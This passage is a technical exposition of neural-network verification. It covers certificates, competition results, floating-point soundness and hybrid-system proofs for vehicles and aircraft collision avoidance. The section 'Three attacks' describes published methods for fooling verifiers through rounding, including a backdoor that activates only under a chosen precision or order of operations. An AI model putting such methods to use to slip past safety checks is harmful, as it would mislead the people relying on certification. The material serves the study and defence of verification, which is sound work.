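In a large network, finding each such maximum requires solving a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints. Faster tools keep only one lower line per unit and substitute the lines into each other layer by layer. For g, they can use g ≥ α(x − 0.5) with any slope α between 0 and 1. With α = 0 or α = 1, the bound on y is 1.5, no better than the interval bound. With α = 0.75, the terms in x cancel and the bound is 1.125, as good as the full triangle's. The verifier α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent on graphics processors (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

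### Splitting into cases

Branch and bound divides the problem wherever the bounds are too loose. In the example, the verifier can split at x = 0.5, where g changes from inactive to active.

- If x ≤ 0.5, then g = 0. The input of h is now at most 1 instead of 1.5, so its upper line becomes h ≤ (2/3)(x + 1). At x = 0.5 this equals 1, and for smaller x it is less. Hence y ≤ 1.
- If x ≥ 0.5, both units are active, and y = (x + 0.5) − (x − 0.5) = 1.

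The claim holds in both cases, so it holds everywhere. In the case x ≤ 0.5, splitting fixed the value of g and tightened the triangle around h.

A verifier that uses only bounds is sound but not complete, since it cannot verify some safe networks, including this one. Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks if the arithmetic is exact. A network with n units has at most 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive units, and in each combination it is a linear function, which a linear program can handle exactly. Good bounds close most branches long before the verifier has fixed every unit.

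Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues presented in 2017, and the later verifier Marabou treat the same problem as constraint solving. They encode the weights, the input region and the forbidden output as linear equations and inequalities, and keep the ReLU conditions, such as h = ReLU(z), in a separate list. A linear-programming solver first looks for values that satisfy the linear part alone. If there are none, the specification holds. If the solver finds values that also satisfy the ReLU conditions, they are a counterexample. Otherwise the verifier picks a ReLU, splits on whether it is active, and repeats the search in both branches. For the forbidden output y > 1, the solver might return x = 0.5, h = 1.125 and g = 0. Since h should be 1, these values violate a ReLU condition, and the verifier has to split.

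Marabou adds a variable for each unit's output minus its input, so a split only changes the bounds of existing variables, without adding equations. Marabou also derives tighter bounds between splits, which often show that a unit is always active or always inactive and needs no split.

### Why the problem is hard

Deciding whether any input in a given region makes a ReLU network produce a forbidden output is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because specifying which units are active reduces it to a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard, and Sälzer and Lange showed in 2021 that it remains NP-hard for very simple networks.

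One of the competition's benchmarks, SAT ReLU, shows why. It translates formulas of 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of three-part "or" clauses can all be true together, into networks with one hidden layer. Each input stands for a logical variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. One way to encode the clause "p or not q or r" is the unit ReLU(q − p − r), which outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The network must also detect inputs between 0 and 1. It can do this with the expression p − ReLU(2p − 1), which is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The formula is satisfiable exactly if some input makes all these quantities 0, so a fast verifier would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

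People used to infer from NP-completeness that the worst case takes exponential time. They were relying on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT needs exponential time. That inference no longer works because an OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. NP-completeness still rules out a polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP. The refutation also doesn't make existing verifiers faster, because their trees of cases can still double with each additional unit. A new algorithm for formulas does not automatically give an equally good one for networks, since the formula that describes a network may be much longer than the network.

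### What current verifiers can do

VNN-COMP has compared neural network verifiers every year since 2020. It has grown quickly. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reported eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the regular track in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, while the 2026 edition ranked 13 tools on 24 benchmarks containing 3,373 problems. Each regular benchmark is worth up to 100 points. Within a benchmark, a correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. The table shows results for eight of the tools.

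| Tool | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Penalised answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

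The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of the problems. It proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Some of those properties allowed changes to only a few pixels. The second-place entry, Vibecheck, is new, and its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

SuperSimple's results indicate how much splitting contributes. It searches for counterexamples and computes linear bounds, but never splits. It found nearly as many counterexamples as the leading tools, but just over a quarter as many proofs. On a benchmark of malware classifiers, it proved 120 properties and the winner proved 121. On a benchmark of larger image classifiers, it proved none and the winner proved 127, although the organisers had removed the cases that simple linear bounds could settle.

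Even the best tools sometimes run out of time. Another benchmark uses six image classifiers trained specifically to be robust and easy to certify. α,β-CROWN ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 60,000 robustness properties and failed to finish on 2,994 of them, or 5%. The training also reduced accuracy. With a perturbation of 8/255 per colour value, the better-certified of two networks for small photographs classified 57% of test images correctly, and the verifier could show that the correct answer was also robust for only 35% of test images.

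Specification languages limit which properties can be stated. The competition's original format, VNN-LIB, could refer to only one network at a time, and stating a hyperproperty in it required special tools. Cordeiro and colleagues also criticised it for having no formal semantics. ONNX, the file format for the networks, had none either, and its documentation gave no mathematical definition of a convolution. This gap is foundational because a verifier is sound only relative to some semantics. VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and a type system and allows several networks in one specification.

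### Wrong answers

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one penalised answer in 2026. The published count combines false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples, so it overstates how often tools certified something false. Agate's developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that writes them out. SobolBox, which received two penalties, estimates a network's output range from samples, so it offers no guarantee of soundness when it reports that a property holds.

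Some benchmarks are designed to catch verifier errors. In SAT ReLU, the designer knows the right answer to every problem in advance. SoundnessBench contains counterexamples that standard search methods are unlikely to find. On SoundnessBench, NeuralSAT received eight penalties and α,β-CROWN received one. α,β-CROWN solved 59 of the 60 problems but lost first place because of its penalty, scoring below Vibecheck, which solved 53 without an error.

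On most other benchmarks nobody knows the right answers, so the organisers accept a claim that a property holds unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. On a benchmark of small vision transformers, ACT reported that all 200 properties hold, whereas α,β-CROWN could prove only 123. The benchmark's designers had already removed the cases where a standard attack succeeds, and no tool found a counterexample in the rest, so ACT received full marks. The scores don't show whether ACT has better methods for these networks or a bug.

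Verifiers are large, heavily optimised programs, so they are likely to contain bugs. Most also use floating-point arithmetic, and rounding errors can make a false claim look true. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues consider it typically infeasible to verify the verifiers themselves (*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, 2025). A certificate removes the need to trust the verifier, because a much simpler program can check the certificate. Proof-carrying code, in which a program arrives with a proof of its own safety, divides the work in the same way.

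### A certificate for the small network

A certificate for "y ≤ 1" consists of a tree of cases and a short calculation for each leaf. The calculations rest on Farkas's lemma: a set of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when some combination of them, with non-negative multipliers, gives an obvious contradiction such as 0 < 0. This is a completeness theorem for linear reasoning, so whenever the inequalities at a leaf have no solution, some list of multipliers proves it. A linear-programming solver finds this list as a by-product of its search.

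The split at x = 0.5 gives a tree with two leaves.

| Leaf | Inequality | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 0.5 | h ≤ (2/3)(x + 1) | 1 |
| | x ≤ 0.5 | 2/3 |
| | g ≥ 0 | 1 |
| x ≥ 0.5 | h ≤ x + 0.5 | 1 |
| | g ≥ x − 0.5 | 1 |

In the leaf x ≤ 0.5, the weighted sum is h + (2/3)x ≤ (2/3)x + 2/3 + 1/3 + g, which simplifies to h − g ≤ 1. In the leaf x ≥ 0.5, the sum is h + x − 0.5 ≤ x + 0.5 + g, which also simplifies to h − g ≤ 1. Since y = h − g, both results rule out the forbidden output y > 1.

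A program checks the certificate by confirming that the leaves cover every x, that each inequality is valid in its leaf, and that the sums are right. The check requires no search and does not depend on how the verifier found the split or the multipliers.

Two of the inequalities, h ≤ (2/3)(x + 1) and h ≤ x + 0.5, depend on how ReLU behaves in the leaf, so linear arithmetic alone cannot justify them. Marabou's proofs justify such steps with bound-tightening lemmas. In the leaf x ≤ 0.5, for example, the proof records a linear calculation showing that the input of h is at most 1, and then the use of a separate ReLU rule to derive h ≤ 1.

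The choice of split affects how many lemmas a proof needs. If the verifier splits at x = −0.5, where h changes from inactive to active, the proof needs no lemmas. In the branch where h is inactive, h = 0 and g ≥ 0, so y ≤ 0. In the branch where h is active, h = x + 0.5 and g ≥ x − 0.5, so y ≤ 1. No further case is necessary because g ≥ x − 0.5 holds for every x.

### What the proofs cost

In 2022 Omri Isac, Clark Barrett, Min Zhang and Guy Katz extended Marabou to produce such proofs. In their tests on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, the proofs contained an average of about 302,000 lists of multipliers, counting those for leaves and for lemmas. Marabou took an average of 266 seconds to find an answer, and its built-in checker took another 66 to confirm the proof. With 16 gigabytes of memory and five hours per query, Marabou solved 123 of 180 queries and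 ran out of memory on the other 57.

Much of this bulk is unnecessary, because the verifier records every lemma in case it is needed. Isac and colleagues remove the unnecessary lemmas in two stages. When a leaf closes, their program traces the lemmas used in the leaf's calculation, the lemmas those depend on, and so on, and the rest can be deleted.

The program then looks for lemmas that a leaf can do without. Suppose a leaf's calculation shows that a quantity that should equal 0 is at most −2. If a lemma's bound accounts for only −1 of this total, the program can replace it with the weaker original bound. The quantity is then at most −1, which is still a contradiction, so the leaf no longer depends on the lemma.

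The next table gives averages for the version that uses the whole proof to select which lemmas to drop. Each cell shows the value before and after minimisation.

| Benchmark | Lists of multipliers | Checking time (s) | Verification time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 → 53,145 | 66.4 → 8.2 | 266 → 288 |
| Control certificates | 163,592 → 51,493 | 13.8 → 2.8 | 87 → 105 |
| Handwritten digits | 49,202 → 11,550 | 1,633 → 365 | 1,278 → 1,406 |
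| Sentence classifiers | 55,067 → 10,063 | 5.9 → 1.0 | 14.7 → 15.9 |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 → 8,027 | 0.32 → 0.11 | 0.55 → 0.59 |
| Wine types | 55,343 → 34,847 | 2.7 → 1.9 | 60.9 → 60.0 |

Proofs shrank by 37% to 82%, but verification took up to 20% longer. The saving is substantial for handwritten digits, where checking a proof had originally taken longer than finding it. On ACAS Xu, tracing dependencies without looking for slack worked best under the memory limit. Marabou then solved 151 of the 180 queries. The other 29 timed out, and none ran out of memory.

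Users give up speed to get a proof from Marabou. Three tools in the competition solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, most of which match Marabou's 180 queries, within about two minutes each, but they gave no proof when they reported that a property holds. Part of the speed difference comes from hardware, since the three tools used graphics processors and Marabou used a single ordinary processor.

The checker is part of the trusted base, so its correctness matters. In 2025, Desmartin and colleagues presented a checker written in Imandra, which is both a programming language and a theorem prover, so that they could prove the checker correct. It does not yet check bound-tightening lemmas, and Isac and colleagues list support for them as future work. For the small network, the checker would be unable to check the certificate that splits at x = 0.5, but could in principle check the one that splits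 at x = −0.5. The limitation is more serious for large networks, because verifiers rely on these lemmas to avoid splitting on most units.

### Proofs for simplified networks

Simplifying the network first can also make proofs smaller. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes proofs with two independent parts. One part shows that a smaller, abstract network has the desired property, and the other shows that this network over-approximates the original, so the property carries over. This combines deduction and search in the same way as the robot arm example with infinitely many speeds, except that both parts now produce evidence for a checker.

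The method proposed by Elboher and colleagues merges units that have similar bounds and replaces their contribution with an interval. In the example, g lies between 0 and 0.5, so the abstract network would compute y as h minus some unknown number in that range. That gives only y ≤ 1.5, so the verifier would have to restore g. If the specification concerned only x ≤ 0.5, g would always be 0 and the verifier could remove it without changing y. To check this part of a proof, a program recomputes the interval and confirms that the remaining weights match those in the original network. Elboher and colleagues describe the method as work in progress and had not yet implemented or evaluated it, so its effect on proof size and running time is unknown.

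The organisers of VNN-COMP have a longer-term goal of requiring tools to supply a proof whenever they report that a property holds. However, the best-performing tools rely on linear relaxations, which Isac and colleagues expect to be harder to support than Marabou's case splits because each relaxation of each non-linear function needs its own proof.

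## The same network on real hardware: whose arithmetic was verified

The certificate for the small network in the previous section relies on real-number arithmetic, in which every sum is exact. Computers usually run neural networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds each result to one of finitely many numbers. A property proved for the network over the reals may therefore not hold for the program that runs.

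### Order and precision

Single precision, the 32-bit format that most machine-learning libraries use by default, keeps 24 significant binary digits, while double precision keeps 53. The number 2²⁴ + 1 needs 25 digits, so single precision rounds it to 2²⁴. Computing 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right therefore gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. Single precision also gives 1 if the program subtracts first, as in 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1.

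The small network, with h = ReLU(x + 0.5), g = ReLU(x − 0.5) and y = h − g, shows the same effect. Over the reals, y is exactly 1 whenever x ≥ 0.5. Single precision can represent the input x = 0.5 + 2⁻²⁴ but not the sum x + 0.5, which lies halfway between two neighbouring single-precision numbers, and the standard rounding rule rounds it to 1. The difference x − 0.5 is exactly 2⁻²⁴, so the program outputs y = 1 − 2⁻²⁴. The specification "y ≥ 1 whenever x ≥ 0.5" therefore holds over the reals but fails in single precision.

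The proof contains no mistake, but it assumes that (a + b) + c always equals a + (b + c), which is false in floating point. The running network is therefore not a model of the proof's axioms, just as the robot arm with a meddling technician was not a model of axiom 2.

One network also corresponds to many programs. Ten numbers can be added in 34,459,425 ways, and the one used on a graphics processor may change from run to run. Fast methods for convolution, a common operation in image classifiers, add variants with their own rounding errors. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out that the exchange format ONNX does not record enough detail to determine which calculation will run.

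### Three attacks

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested whether these differences could defeat a verifier in practice. They trained robust classifiers for handwritten digits and small photographs and analysed them with MIPVerify, a complete verifier that passes the problem to a commercial optimisation solver. They then ran the networks with five PyTorch implementations of convolution, two for CPUs and three for GPUs.

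For each implementation, they found pairs of images where MIPVerify certified the first as robust, but the running network put the second in a different class even though it was within the permitted distance of the first. They adjusted the brightness of a natural image until the verifier only just certified it, then searched the permitted region for a point where rounding changed the network's answer. The attack is easier if the adversary also chooses the network's weights, and that version also defeated CROWN, an incomplete verifier based on linear bounds. An untrusted supplier could choose the weights this way if a company used a verifier to decide whether to accept its network.

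In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) exploited rounding inside the verifier, whose solver also computes in floating point. Even in double precision, adding 1 to 2⁵³ returns 2⁵³. The researchers built networks whose actual robustness differed from what the verifier computed. Verifiers that round propagated bounds outwards avoid this problem, as does checking a certificate in exact arithmetic.

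Neither precaution stops a third attack. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity argued in 2025 that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness, as *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) notes. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds, though computed in floating point, contain the network's output in real arithmetic. It is practically sound if its bounds contain every output the deployed program can produce in its actual environment.

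Interval bound propagation shows the difference. To be theoretically sound, it rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. For 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 it gives the interval [1, 1], which contains the real answer but not the 0 that a program gets by adding first in single precision. If no overflow occurs, the interval is sure to contain the program's output under two conditions:

- The verifier performs the same operations in the same order as the program.
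- The program's number format can represent every number in the verifier's format.

Under these conditions, the ends of each interval are numbers the program could produce, so rounding to the nearest number can't carry a result past them. For example, evaluating 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ in that order with single-precision intervals gives [0, 2], which contains both possible answers, 0 and 1. Double-precision intervals give [1, 1], which excludes 0, so a verifier can be less reliable when it uses higher precision than the program. The first condition is hard to meet on hardware that changes the order of operations.

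The attack uses this gap to hide a backdoor. Part of the network performs a calculation whose result depends on precision or on the order of operations, and the network swaps its classes when the result indicates the chosen environment. The backdoor never activates over the reals, so a theoretically sound verifier can certify the network and be correct under its own assumptions. The three researchers knew of no sound verifier that could avoid being misled by their networks.

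### Adding rounding to the certificate

These attacks rely on unusual inputs or weights, so they don't show how often rounding invalidates certificates for ordinary networks. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured this for a formally verified certifier that computes in exact rational arithmetic. The certifier compares the network's margin at an input x, which is the highest score minus a competing class's score, with Lε, where L bounds how much the margin can change per unit of distance. If the margin exceeds Lε for every competing class, no input within distance ε of x changes the answer.

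For three ordinary image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only at distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter. At the usual distances, a search found no ordinary 8-bit image that refuted any test image's certificate. Murray then altered the weights so that large constants cancelled over the reals but left rounding errors. The altered networks lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, and the certifier's results for them hardly changed. The search now refuted 24 of 9,549 certificates for handwritten digits, 2.5% of those for clothing images and 7.9% of those for small photographs.

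A larger L would not help, because rounding can move a network's output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray instead adds two allowances for rounding and requires, for every competing class,

m(x) − Lε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0,

where m(x) is now the margin that the floating-point network computes. E₁ bounds the effect of rounding on the margin at x, and E₂ bounds it at every input within ε of x. The proof needs both because it passes from the floating-point margin at x to the real one, uses L to reach the real margin at the other input, and then returns to floating point there.

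The certifier computes the allowances layer by layer. If D bounds the rounding error entering a layer, then αD + β bounds the error leaving it, where α limits how much the layer can magnify existing errors and β covers the new ones. When a unit adds n products, the new error from normal-sized numbers is at most (1 + u)ⁿ − 1 times the sum of the products' absolute values, in whatever order the program adds them. In single precision, u is 2⁻²⁴, so the error factor for a unit with 3,072 inputs is about 0.02%. In 16-bit floating point, u is 2⁻¹¹ and the factor for the same unit is about 350%, which makes the bound useless. The certifier also confirms that no intermediate result overflows.

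The table gives the percentage of test inputs that the certifier could certify. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in double precision before deployment and used measurements from that run to tighten the bounds.

| Task | Ignoring rounding | Allowing for rounding | Allowing for rounding, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.7 | 95.5 | 95.7 |
| Clothing images | 83.7 | 82.2 | 83.0 |
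| Small photographs | 46.1 | 18.9 | 33.0 |
| Particle physics events | 82.9 | 76.8 | 81.6 |
| Handwritten characters, 62 classes | 86.2 | 85.0 | 85.7 |
| Handwritten characters, 47 classes | 77.8 | 74.1 | 76.2 |

The loss is largest for small photographs because their inputs are large compared with the permitted change, and rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers. Network size doesn't explain the loss, since the 62-class network has the same architecture and loses only about one point. The networks have five to twelve hidden layers with at most 1,024 units each, and certifying an input takes a few milliseconds on a laptop. The method certifies no inputs in 16-bit floating point.

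Murray proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, taking a few standard facts about matrices as axioms. The certifier that produced these results is a separate Python program of about 2,000 lines, which nobody has verified. The theory also assumes that the activation function introduces no rounding, which is true of ReLU but not of the sigmoid.

### One network with several meanings

TorchLean, which appeared in February 2026, makes the choice of arithmetic part of every theorem. It is a framework for defining, running and verifying neural networks in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant whose small kernel checks every proof. TorchLean turns a network into a computation graph, a list of operations that shows which results feed into which. In logical terms the graph is a piece of syntax, and TorchLean interprets it in several ways:

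- Over the real numbers, each operation is exact.
- Over 32-bit floats, a definition written in Lean fixes each result bit by bit.
- Over intervals, each operation returns a range.
- Over affine forms, each operation returns linear bounds.

A theorem about the graph has to specify which meaning it uses. George and colleagues also distinguish what they prove from what a program checks and what they assume.

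| Part of the system | Status |
|---|---|
| Gradients of a graph over the reals | Proved, given a correct derivative rule for each operation |
| Translation of network code into a graph | Proved for a simple class of programs without gradients |
| Interval and linear bounds | Proved for a selection of operations |
| Agreement of 32-bit arithmetic with "compute exactly, then round" | Proved for basic operations when all values stay finite |
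| Certificates from external verifiers | Checked by a program written in Lean |
| Programs for graphics processors | Assumed or tested |
| Agreement of real hardware with the 32-bit definition | Assumed |

The fourth row connects two descriptions of floating point, both inside Lean. The bit-level version can run and handles special values such as infinity, while the rounding version is easier to use in proofs about accumulated error. The last row connects either description to a physical chip. TorchLean can state this connection as an explicit hypothesis of a theorem, so a reader sees which rounding mode, order of addition and treatment of very small numbers the guarantee requires.

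The same limit applies to attention, an operation used in language models. TorchLean contains a proof that FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention, gives the same mathematical result as the ordinary method. The proof covers the operation's specification in Lean but not the GPU code that runs it.

The verified networks are small. The simplest example has a single layer that turns 64 pixel values into scores for ten digits. It classified 349 of 360 test images correctly, and the Lean checker confirmed robustness for 318. On 30 problems modelled on the verification competition, TorchLean proved six using its own bounds. An external verifier found bounds for 13, but its results count as TorchLean guarantees only after the Lean checker has replayed them.

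When replaying the competition-style problems, the checker used Lean's fast built-in floating-point numbers, which TorchLean treats as outside the logic, so these results depend on trusting the runtime as well as on the proofs. TorchLean's bit-level arithmetic would avoid that dependence but is slow. In one step of an experiment with a neural controller, it took about 1,212 seconds, compared with about 0.015 seconds in Python.

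### Verified arithmetic operations

*FloatLib* (George, Adkisson and Anandkumar, September 2026) is a Lean library for individual arithmetic operations. It contains several implementations of operations such as addition and division, including lookup tables for very short formats and faster algorithms for longer ones. Each implementation in its certified interface has a proof that it returns exactly the specified result on every input, including infinities and positive and negative zero. Further theorems relate these results to real arithmetic. For addition in standard binary formats, for example, a finite result differs from the exact sum by at most half the spacing between neighbouring numbers.

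The specification must define where rounding happens. For example, ax + b can be computed in two ways in a 24-bit format that keeps 16 significant digits. If a = 1 + 2⁻⁹, x = 1 − 2⁻⁹ and b = −1, rounding after the multiplication and again after the addition gives 0, while a fused operation, which rounds only once, gives −2⁻¹⁸. FloatLib treats these as different operations with different specifications.

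FloatLib proves that dot products, the weighted sums inside a network, can be computed exactly until a final rounding in posits, an alternative number format. This requires a wide accumulator and fewer than 2³¹ products, and it means the order of addition doesn't affect the result. FloatLib has not verified a whole network and does not automatically analyze how rounding errors accumulate through a program.

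The library's arithmetic runs in software, which is slower than hardware arithmetic. A single-precision addition took 138.6 nanoseconds in FloatLib's benchmark and 22.9 in SoftFloat, an established C library. More than 102 million test cases found no errors in FloatLib's binary arithmetic. Its proofs still depend on Lean's compiler and runtime to execute the verified functions correctly, and they do not cover a processor's own floating-point instructions. FloatLib can relate some of its operations to a logical description of floating point in newer versions of Lean, but that description of the hardware's behaviour does not prove that the chip follows it.

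### Closing the remaining gap

Verifying a network's source code is one way to bring the proof closer to the deployed program. A few researchers implement the network, usually in C, and apply software verifiers to the code. The code specifies the order of operations, which an ONNX file leaves open, but the compiler can still change that order and is therefore part of the trusted base.

Another option is to check individual runs. *TAO* (2025) describes a protocol for confirming that somebody ran a network as agreed, without requiring different machines to produce identical bits. It accepts results within a tolerance for each operation, based on floating-point error bounds and measured errors, and traces any dispute to a single operation that can be rechecked. This tests the assumption that hardware follows the specification, but only for the runs somebody checks. A backdoor that opens in one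 environment could go unnoticed until the network runs there.

Developers can also avoid floating point. Jia and Rinard suggest quantized networks, which replace floating-point numbers with low-precision ones. A common choice is fixed-point arithmetic, in which every number is an integer multiplied by a fixed scale such as 2⁻¹⁶. Addition is then exact and independent of order unless it overflows. The small network only adds and subtracts, so with this scale it outputs exactly 1 for every representable x from 0.5 to 1. Multiplication still needs care because the product of two such numbers has twice as many digits after the binary point, and the program usually has to shorten it. Quantization also changes the function the network computes, so a certificate for the original network does not automatically apply to the quantized one.

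## Aircraft collision avoidance: a proof that covers unlimited time

The guarantees for neural networks so far concern one output at a time. When a network steers a vehicle, each output changes where the vehicle goes and therefore what the network receives next. Safety then depends on the whole sequence of decisions and on the motion between them. Systems that combine a computer's discrete steps with continuous motion are called hybrid systems, and a proof by induction can show that they stay safe for any length of time.

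### Programs that contain differential equations

Differential dynamic logic, or dL, describes a hybrid system as a program. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, introduces the logic and KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for it. The programs have these building blocks:

| Program | Effect |
|---|---|
| x := e | Set x to the value of e |
| x := ∗ | Set x to any real number |
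| ?Q | Continue if Q is true, otherwise discard the run |
| x′ = f(x) & Q | Let x follow the differential equation for any length of time while Q stays true |
| α ∪ β | Run either α or β |
| α; β | Run α, then β |
| α∗ | Repeat α any finite number of times, including zero |

The formula [α]φ is true in a state if φ holds after every run of α that starts there, and ⟨α⟩φ is true if φ holds after at least one such run. A safety claim has the form P → [α]φ, where P describes the permitted starting states. A loop can stop after any number of iterations and a differential equation after any length of time, so [α]φ covers every moment of the motion, with no time limit.

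### A braking car

Let d be a car's distance from a stationary obstacle, v its speed and b its deceleration under braking. While the car brakes, it follows d′ = −v, v′ = −b & v ≥ 0, where the last condition keeps it from reversing. It needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, so it stops in time if v² ≤ 2bd. At 20 m/s with a deceleration of 5 m/s², stopping takes 4 seconds and 40 metres.

The proof uses a differential invariant, a condition that the motion preserves because of how its two sides change, so it does not have to solve the differential equation. The left side of v² ≤ 2bd changes at the rate 2v·v′ = −2bv, and the right side changes at the same rate, 2b·d′ = −2bv, so if the inequality holds at the start, it holds throughout. It also implies d ≥ 0, because v² is never negative. As with the robot arm, the specification alone, d ≥ 0, is too weak to serve as the invariant. A car one metre from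 the obstacle at 20 m/s satisfies it and then crashes.

A more realistic controller makes a new decision at least every T seconds and may also accelerate, at up to A:

( (a := −b ∪ (?G; a := ∗; ?(−b ≤ a ≤ A))); t := 0; {d′ = −v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ T} )∗

The controller can always brake. It can choose another acceleration only if the guard G holds, which states that the car could still stop after accelerating at A for T seconds:

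(v + AT)² ≤ 2b(d − vT − AT²/2).

Suppose A is 2 m/s² and T is half a second. A car at 20 m/s could cover 10.25 metres and reach 21 m/s before the next decision, and it would need another 44.1 metres to stop. G therefore requires a distance of at least 54.35 metres.

The invariant for the loop is v ≥ 0 ∧ v² ≤ 2bd, which the proof assumes of the starting state. To show that each round preserves it, the axioms of dL break the round into its parts:

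1. [α; β]φ is equivalent to [α][β]φ, which separates the decision from the motion.
2. [α ∪ β]φ is equivalent to [α]φ ∧ [β]φ, which gives one case for braking and one for the other choices.
3. The differential invariant settles the braking case.
4. [?Q]φ is equivalent to Q → φ, so G becomes an assumption in the other case. After s seconds, the speed is at most v + As and the remaining distance is at least d − vs − As²/2. The worst moment is s = T, and G covers it.

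The remaining formulas contain no programs, only arithmetic on real numbers.

The controller in this proof is a control envelope, which describes a range of safe choices, so the proof applies to every controller that stays within that range. Engineers can also compute guards like G, using the method in *CESAR* (2023). In the paper's example, a train may always brake but may accelerate only when it is far enough from the end of its track.

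### Complete relative to what?

*The Complete Proof Theory of Hybrid Systems* (Platzer, 2012) proves two completeness theorems for dL. The first states that every valid formula can be derived from valid formulas about differential equations alone. The second states that, with an extra axiom about approximation added to the calculus, every valid formula can also be derived from valid formulas about discrete programs alone.

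Neither of Platzer's theorems conflicts with Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The program x := 0; (x := x + 1)∗ can end with x = n if and only if n is a natural number, so dL can express the arithmetic of addition and multiplication. Like second-order logic, dL therefore has no sound and complete proof system whose proofs a program can check. Platzer's theorems take all valid formulas of one fragment as given, and no algorithm can list those formulas. The theorems show that combining discrete steps with continuous motion adds no further source of incompleteness.

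The second theorem is more surprising, because step-by-step approximations of motion contain errors. Consider a point that moves around a circle by x′ = y, y′ = −x. Euler's method approximates this motion with jumps of length h in the current direction, and each jump multiplies x² + y² by 1 + h². A point that starts on the unit circle never leaves the disc x² + y² ≤ 1, but its Euler approximation leaves at the first jump, however small h is. The approximation axiom allows for such errors by requiring a margin around the approximate path. A differential invariant proves directly that the point stays in the disc, since x² + y² changes at the rate 2xy − 2yx = 0.

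The theorems mean that the invariants needed to prove a true safety claim always exist, and that dL can express them. Platzer and Tan also showed that, when invariants use only real arithmetic, dL can prove every true invariant of a differential equation and disprove every false one. An engineer whose proof fails can then look for a better invariant or a calculation that takes less computing, and need not suspect that the calculus lacks a rule.

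One class of claims needs no such assumption. *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability* (Abou El Wafa and Platzer, 2026) considers claims of the form ⟨α⟩φ, which say that some run of α reaches a state where φ is true. It requires strict inequalities, so that a sufficiently small disturbance cannot make a true claim false. For example, a controller may test whether a value lies within 0.1 of a target, but not whether it equals the target exactly. Every true claim of this kind has a proof in dL. The theorem does not cover safety claims in general, which concern all runs.

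A proof ends with formulas of real arithmetic, which Tarski proved decidable, but the time needed to decide them can grow doubly exponentially with the number of alternations between "for all" and "there is". KeYmaera X passes these formulas to Mathematica or to the solver Z3. Its core has fewer than 2,000 lines of code, but the external solver must also be trusted unless its answer comes with a certificate that KeYmaera X can check.

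### Safe regions for ACAS X

The US Federal Aviation Administration designed ACAS X to succeed TCAS, the collision avoidance system whose development began in the 1970s. ACAS X tells pilots to change or keep their vertical speed, for example "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". It is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. It selects its advice using a large table of scores. The designers computed the scores with a heavy penalty for near collisions and a small one for each alert, which reduces interruptions but leaves some risk.

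In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) proved in dL where each advisory is safe, and then compared the table's choices with those safe regions. They did not try to verify the table directly because it divides the possible encounters into more than 29 million regions.

The first model resembles the one for the braking car. In each round, the system keeps its current advisory or issues a new one that passes a test L. The pilot then chooses any vertical acceleration that complies with the advisory, and the aircraft move. The theorem is that no near collision ever occurs if L holds at the start.

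The definition of L uses the slowest response that an advisory allows. After "climb at 1,500", a pilot in level flight must accelerate upwards at a quarter of gravity or more until the aircraft climbs at 25 feet per second. The slowest response gains 39 feet in the first three seconds and 25 feet every second after that. All other compliant paths lie above this one, so an intruder is safe if it always stays beside or below the danger zone that moves along the slowest path. If the intruder is flying level at the same height, the aircraft needs about 5.6 seconds to gain 100 feet. At a closing speed of 800 feet per second, the advisory is therefore safe if the aircraft are more than about 4,940 feet apart.

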